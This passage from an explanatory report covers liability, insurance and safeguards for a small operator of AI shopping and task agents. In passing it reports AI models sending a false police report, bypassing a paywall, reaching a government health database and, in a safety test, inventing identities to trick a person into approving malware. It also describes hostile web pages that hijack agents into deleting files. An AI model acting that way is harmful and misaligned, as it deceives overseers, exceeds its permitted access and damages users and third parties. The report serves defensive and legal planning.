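OpenAI is right that other companies have this problem too. On 12 November, four nonprofits, with LASST among their lawyers, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The incidents it attributes to OpenAI include access to an Australian government health database. Johnson treats hacks by models at Meta and Google as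 part of the same legal problem. Lotz cites reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of troubling behaviour by agents, though many of those may turn out to be minor.

OpenAI could use these incidents to argue that it met the industry's normal standard of care. American courts have long been sceptical of that argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried reliable radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Each new disclosure also makes the next break-in easier for both operators and labs to foresee.

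### Allegations that would fit a commercial operator

An operator usually rents a released model with the provider's safeguards in place, whereas OpenAI had removed safeguards from an experimental model. A claim that the operator knowingly used a dangerous model would therefore start out weaker than the same claim against OpenAI. It would become stronger if the operator's logs showed the agent trying passwords it had found, or if a website had already complained.

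The allegation about missing monitoring fits the example company more closely. OpenAI had alerts and people to read them, but the warnings reached different teams and nobody connected them in time. At the example company, a support worker might receive the hotel's complaint while an engineer sees an odd login in the records, and neither tells the other. A company with 2,000 subscribers may have no alerts.

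OpenAI also concludes in its report that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is reassuring for customers, but it shows that OpenAI already had a precaution that would probably have worked. OpenAI could explain that it removed safeguards to measure what the models could do. An operator that switched off a provider's safety feature because it slowed the agent down would have a much weaker excuse.

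Public promises may be the greatest danger for a small company. If its sign-up page says "We monitor everything your agent does" but nobody looks at the logs, the state could bring a deception claim before any agent breaks into anything. If all 2,000 subscribers were in California and a court counted one violation per subscriber, the maximum penalty would be $5 million, more than ten times the company's yearly revenue. A judge would probably impose far less on a business of that size. The company could avoid the claim by deleting the sentence or monitoring agents as promised.

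## Setting limits, keeping records and responding to an incident

After an accident, the example company will have to show a court, a regulator or its model provider what it did to prevent the harm. Each precaution helps with only some claims.

| Safeguard | Claims and sanctions it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before irreversible acts | Negligence claims; providers' human-review rules; disputes over what the subscriber agreed to | Interruptions, and no unattended work on those tasks |
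| Spending caps | Subscribers' claims over wrong purchases; runaway model bills | Some legitimate purchases fail |
| Lists of permitted sites and servers | Computer-access and contract claims; data-protection fines | Less choice for subscribers, and staff time for reviews |
| Narrow, revocable credentials | Data-protection fines; claims after a theft | More sign-ins |
| Honest identification to sites | Computer-access claims; EU transparency fines; loss of the model for evading a site's rules | Some sites will block the agent |
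| Per-user logs | Suspension of the whole service; any lawsuit in which the facts are disputed | A store of private information that can leak |
| A way to stop all agents | Negligence claims after a warning; injunctions | Interrupted tasks for innocent subscribers |

### Making the safeguards work

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority expects businesses to have people check an agent's work, but an approval screen helps only if the information on it is true. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, according to the think tank CSIS's paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. In one run, a model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update that concealed malware. Safety tests are a poor guide to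 how often a shopping agent misbehaves, but an agent could deceive a subscriber in the same way.

The company's own code should fill in the approval screen, taking the shop, price and recipient from the request it is about to send, not from the model's description of it. Each approval should cover one request. If the price rises from $180 to $210 before checkout, the software should require a new approval.

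Spending caps should also be set in code or on the payment card, because a model can ignore an instruction to stay under $200. The company needs a separate cap on its own model bill. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a scenario from the insurer Cowbell in which a quoting agent enters a loop, keeps launching more agents and sends customers wrong prices. In this scenario, weak spending controls let the charges build up until the business suspends the system.

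Lists of permitted servers need upkeep because more than a third of the connectors PromptArmor tracked changed within six weeks. If each check takes half an hour, reviewing 30 servers takes 15 hours of staff time a month.

A credential should give an agent access only to what its task requires. For example, an agent looking for a free hour needs to read a calendar but not change it. Spain's data protection authority advises against permanent authorisations, so access should expire or at least be easy to withdraw. The company's own API key also needs protection, because a thief can use it to run up model charges on the company's account, an attack insurers call "LLMjacking".

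An agent that identifies itself honestly may lose access to some sites, but honest identification fits the European Commission's guidelines and helps the company answer a site's complaint.

A useful log records the time, the subscriber's identifier, the instruction, the model's request, the site or server involved, and any approval. It should leave out passwords and card numbers. The text of the pages the agent read can prove a prompt injection, but it may also contain other people's secrets, so the company could keep it for only 30 days. It could keep the shorter action records for three years, which is how long California generally allows to sue over damaged personal property.

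The company should also be able to extract one person's entries from the log, so that it can answer a request from an injured outsider without revealing what its other subscribers were doing. Hugging Face made a similar request when it asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions during the July break-in, and CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed.

The stop control has to work outside the model. It should block new requests, pause scheduled tasks and revoke credentials. Separate switches for each subscriber, site and tool server would let the company contain most problems without interrupting service for all 2,000 people. Someone must also be authorized to use the stop control at any hour.

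### What an approval screen is worth

Suppose each of the 2,000 subscribers gives the agent 50 tasks a month, 1 task in 10,000 causes harm, and the average harmful error costs $400. These figures are invented.

Expected loss = tasks × error rate × average loss = 100,000 × 0.0001 × $400 = $4,000 a month

That comes to ten harmful errors a month, which cost $2 of each subscriber's $20 fee. If the company requires approval for 5% of tasks, subscribers will see 5,000 approval screens a month. The benefit depends on which tasks the company picks and how carefully subscribers read the screens.

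| Tasks that need approval | Share of harmful errors in those tasks | Share of those errors subscribers catch | Errors prevented | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 0 | $4,000 |
| A random 5% | 5% | 80% | 0.4 | $3,840 |
| The riskiest 5% | 60% | 80% | 4.8 | $2,080 |
| The riskiest 5%, if most people click without reading | 60% | 10% | 0.6 | $3,760 |

Careful review of the riskiest tasks saves $1,920 a month. Each subscriber would see two or three approval screens a month, and at 15 seconds a screen, subscribers would spend about 21 hours in total. The screens would have to drive away 96 subscribers before the lost revenue matched the savings, so the company can tolerate annoying subscribers a little. Adding screens for trivial tasks would probably make review less careful, because people who approve 20 harmless actions a day stop reading the screens.

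Rare, large losses could account for most of the $400 average. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 harmful errors cost $100 each and the other one costs $300,100. The average would still be $400, but in most months the company would pay only $1,000 and might conclude that its agent was safe. With 120 errors a year, it would have about an 11% chance each year of at least one large loss, which would exceed 60% of its annual revenue. The company should therefore choose tasks for approval by the worst harm each could cause. If the 5% chosen for approval included every task capable of causing the large loss, and subscribers caught 80% of those errors, the yearly chance would fall to about 2%.

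Real losses vary even more. CSIS lists C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million for the engineering firm Arup after a deepfake fraud, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. The average is about $409 million, far from all four figures. The cases also have little in common, since criminals caused Arup's loss and the Google figure is only what a claimant demanded. An operator can't use them to estimate the cost of a typical agent error.

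The calculation also assumes that errors happen independently, which isn't true when many agents read the same hostile page or many companies use the same faulty model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon warns that insurers cannot afford for one provider's mistake to cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

### What user terms can and cannot do

Because model providers cap their own liability, the companies that build on their models have an obvious reason to pass losses on to subscribers.

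Terms work well for setting rules. They can list forbidden uses, allow immediate account suspension, require the subscriber to have the right to use every account the agent enters, and explain which actions need approval. They can also give the company a claim against a subscriber who deliberately misuses the agent. A subscriber's promise to cover "any claim arising from your use" is much weaker. A court might well find it unfair to make Daniel repay everything the company owed Priya, because he asked only for a print shop and the company left out the confirmation screen. Most subscribers couldn't pay such a sum anyway.

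A liability cap can limit what subscribers recover for ordinary carelessness, but the law restricts it. California does not let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) the state's Supreme Court applied that rule to clauses that limit damages without excluding them entirely. If managers knew the agent was deleting files and deliberately let it continue, the $240 cap might not protect the company. British and EU law also make unfair terms unenforceable against consumers, even those who clicked "I agree".

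The terms don't bind regulators or strangers such as Priya. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that an employee's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing the employer. A consumer regulator could also treat a misleading waiver as a separate violation.

### Insurance in 2026

The company can pay for a $100 error out of revenue but would want insurance against a $300,100 one. Many business policies do not mention AI and may therefore cover losses it causes. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that lawyers call this "silent AI" coverage and that insurers are now ending it.

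In January, Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that remove general liability cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. The definition of generative AI, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any machine-learning system able "to create content or responses". The language model behind an agent fits that definition. Some insurers write their own definitions, and Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* notes that these increasingly name autonomous agents.

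The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation that AI was involved might be enough to remove cover. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the exclusion is for policies that cover directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties, so it could affect the insurance a software company relies on most.

CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites an April report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. By August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 generative-AI exclusion records in force. But filings do not show how many customers have lost cover. AIG, for example, obtained permission to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so. In July,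 ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The difficult cases involve no conventional attacker and no unauthorized login. If hidden text hijacks Daniel's agent, the company can point to an attacker. But an insurer may say that no cyber event took place if the agent exceeds his $200 limit on its own, using a card he gave it. The company should also check how its policy defines "user", since a definition limited to employees and contractors might leave out an agent.

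| Policy | What it may cover | Possible gap for the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Injury and damage to physical property | Standard forms do not treat electronic data as tangible property, so Priya's files may fall outside even without an AI exclusion |
| Technology errors and omissions | Losses that others suffer from a faulty service | An added AI exclusion could remove most of the cover |
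| Cyber | Break-ins, stolen data and recovery costs | An agent that misused access it was meant to have |
| Standalone AI liability | Agents that exceed their authority, and resulting claims | The policy may exclude companies that sell AI services |

The company also risks overstating its safeguards. Jones Day's *aeye on coverage maximizing insurance for ai risks amid emerging exclusions* (2026) suggests that directors-and-officers and cyber insurance policies may cover investigations into exaggerated claims about AI.

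Dedicated AI policies offer limits from $2 million to $50 million, with premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Some do not suit a small operator that rents its model. AXA XL's generative-AI extension covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not users of third-party services such as ChatGPT. Another insurer, Testudo, planned to decline vendors that sell AI technology as a service because it expected errors-and-omissions policies to cover them.

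Cowbell's policy is closer to what the example company needs. It will be available from 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). It can apply when an agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without required approval or exposes data. It may cover the cost of containing the incident, preserving evidence and correcting false output, as well as some lost funds and legal claims. But Cowbell designed it for businesses whose agents act on the business's own behalf. The example company's agents act for subscribers, so the company should get written confirmation that the policy covers them. Cowbell sells the policy on a non-admitted basis, which usually means that a state guarantee fund will not pay claims if the insurer fails.

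The insurer Cowbell assesses applicants on how they monitor their AI tools, what authority those tools have and what controls govern them. Underwriters at Beazley, another insurer, ask structured questions about AI governance. The company should answer such questions accurately, because an insurer may be able to cancel a policy over an important false statement. For example, promising to review every payment would be dangerous if staff reviewed only a sample.

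Insurers and some brokers disagree about how broad AI exclusions should be. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, told investors that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been very few claims so far (Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions at Verisk, argues that without them some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. Insurers do find the risk hard to price, because they have few past claims to learn from and even Anthropic calls liability for autonomous AI an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. But a broad exclusion would leave the example company paying for insurance that covered almost none of its work, because its agent uses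 AI in every task.

CSIS hopes that insurers will eventually reward good safety practices with lower premiums. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers largely failed to do this, because they competed on price and enforced their security requirements unevenly. Having insurance is therefore weak evidence that a company's controls are good enough.

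### The order of work after an incident

Suppose Priya emails at 9:00 on a Saturday to say that an agent has deleted her folder. The company's logs show that 50 subscribers' agents read the same hostile review page. The company should work in this order, starting later steps early if a deadline requires it:

1. **Stop the agents.** Suspend every agent that read the page, block the page and revoke the agents' credentials. If the affected agents can't be identified, stop all of them. In the hosted version, pause the machines without wiping them, because they may hold evidence.
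2. **Preserve the records.** Turn off automatic deletion and copy the logs to storage that staff can't edit. Save the hostile page before its author removes it, and record which model and instructions the service was using. Ask the model provider to keep its records too.
3. **Identify whose systems and data the agents touched.** Search for every action after an agent read the page. List the outsiders as well as the subscribers, since the owner of a shared folder may not be a customer.
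4. **Notify the people affected and the authorities.** Tell them what happened, what they can do and what remains unknown. Contact the insurer on the same day, before hiring investigators or offering compensation.
5. **Tell the model provider.** Anthropic has an email address for reports of harmful output. An early report with times and subscriber identifiers may also help if the company later has to appeal a suspension.
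6. **Correct public statements.** Remove promises that the incident has shown to be false. If the agent sent false messages, send each recipient a correction.

Who must be notified depends partly on the type of harm. Under the GDPR, destroying personal data can be a breach even if nobody stole it, so the company may have to notify the authority within 72 hours. California's breach-notification law mainly concerns unauthorized people acquiring certain kinds of data, so it normally wouldn't cover a deletion alone. If the hidden text also made the agent send files to the attacker, the company might have to notify California residents within 30 days of discovering the breach.

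### When duties conflict

Suppose Maria's agent was one of the 50, and on Monday she asks the company to delete everything it holds about her. The GDPR gives her a right to erasure, except for data needed to bring or defend legal claims. The company should keep the records of the incident, restrict access to them, delete her unrelated data, and tell her what it kept and why. If it deleted everything, a court could penalise it for destroying evidence. The exception doesn't allow it to keep everything indefinitely, so it should delete the remaining records when it no longer needs them for a claim.

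The victim's interest in knowing what happened can conflict with other people's privacy. Priya needs to know which of her files the agent deleted and when, but she doesn't need Daniel's other instructions or the names of the other 49 subscribers. The company can give her the log entries about her folder and keep the full log in case a court orders it to disclose more.

Insurance can also make it harder to treat victims well. Many liability policies forbid the insured company to admit fault or promise payment without the insurer's consent. The company can still apologise for what happened, explain how to restore deleted files and meet its legal deadlines. It shouldn't delay a required notice to wait for the insurer's answer.

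A deadline for giving notice can also fall before the company knows the full extent of the damage. On Saturday afternoon, when nobody has checked all 50 accounts, the company can accurately say that it has stopped the agents, that they deleted files in at least one shared folder, and that it is still checking the others. It has no basis yet for announcing that "no customer data was affected". If a later search finds more damage, the company can add to its notice without retracting it.
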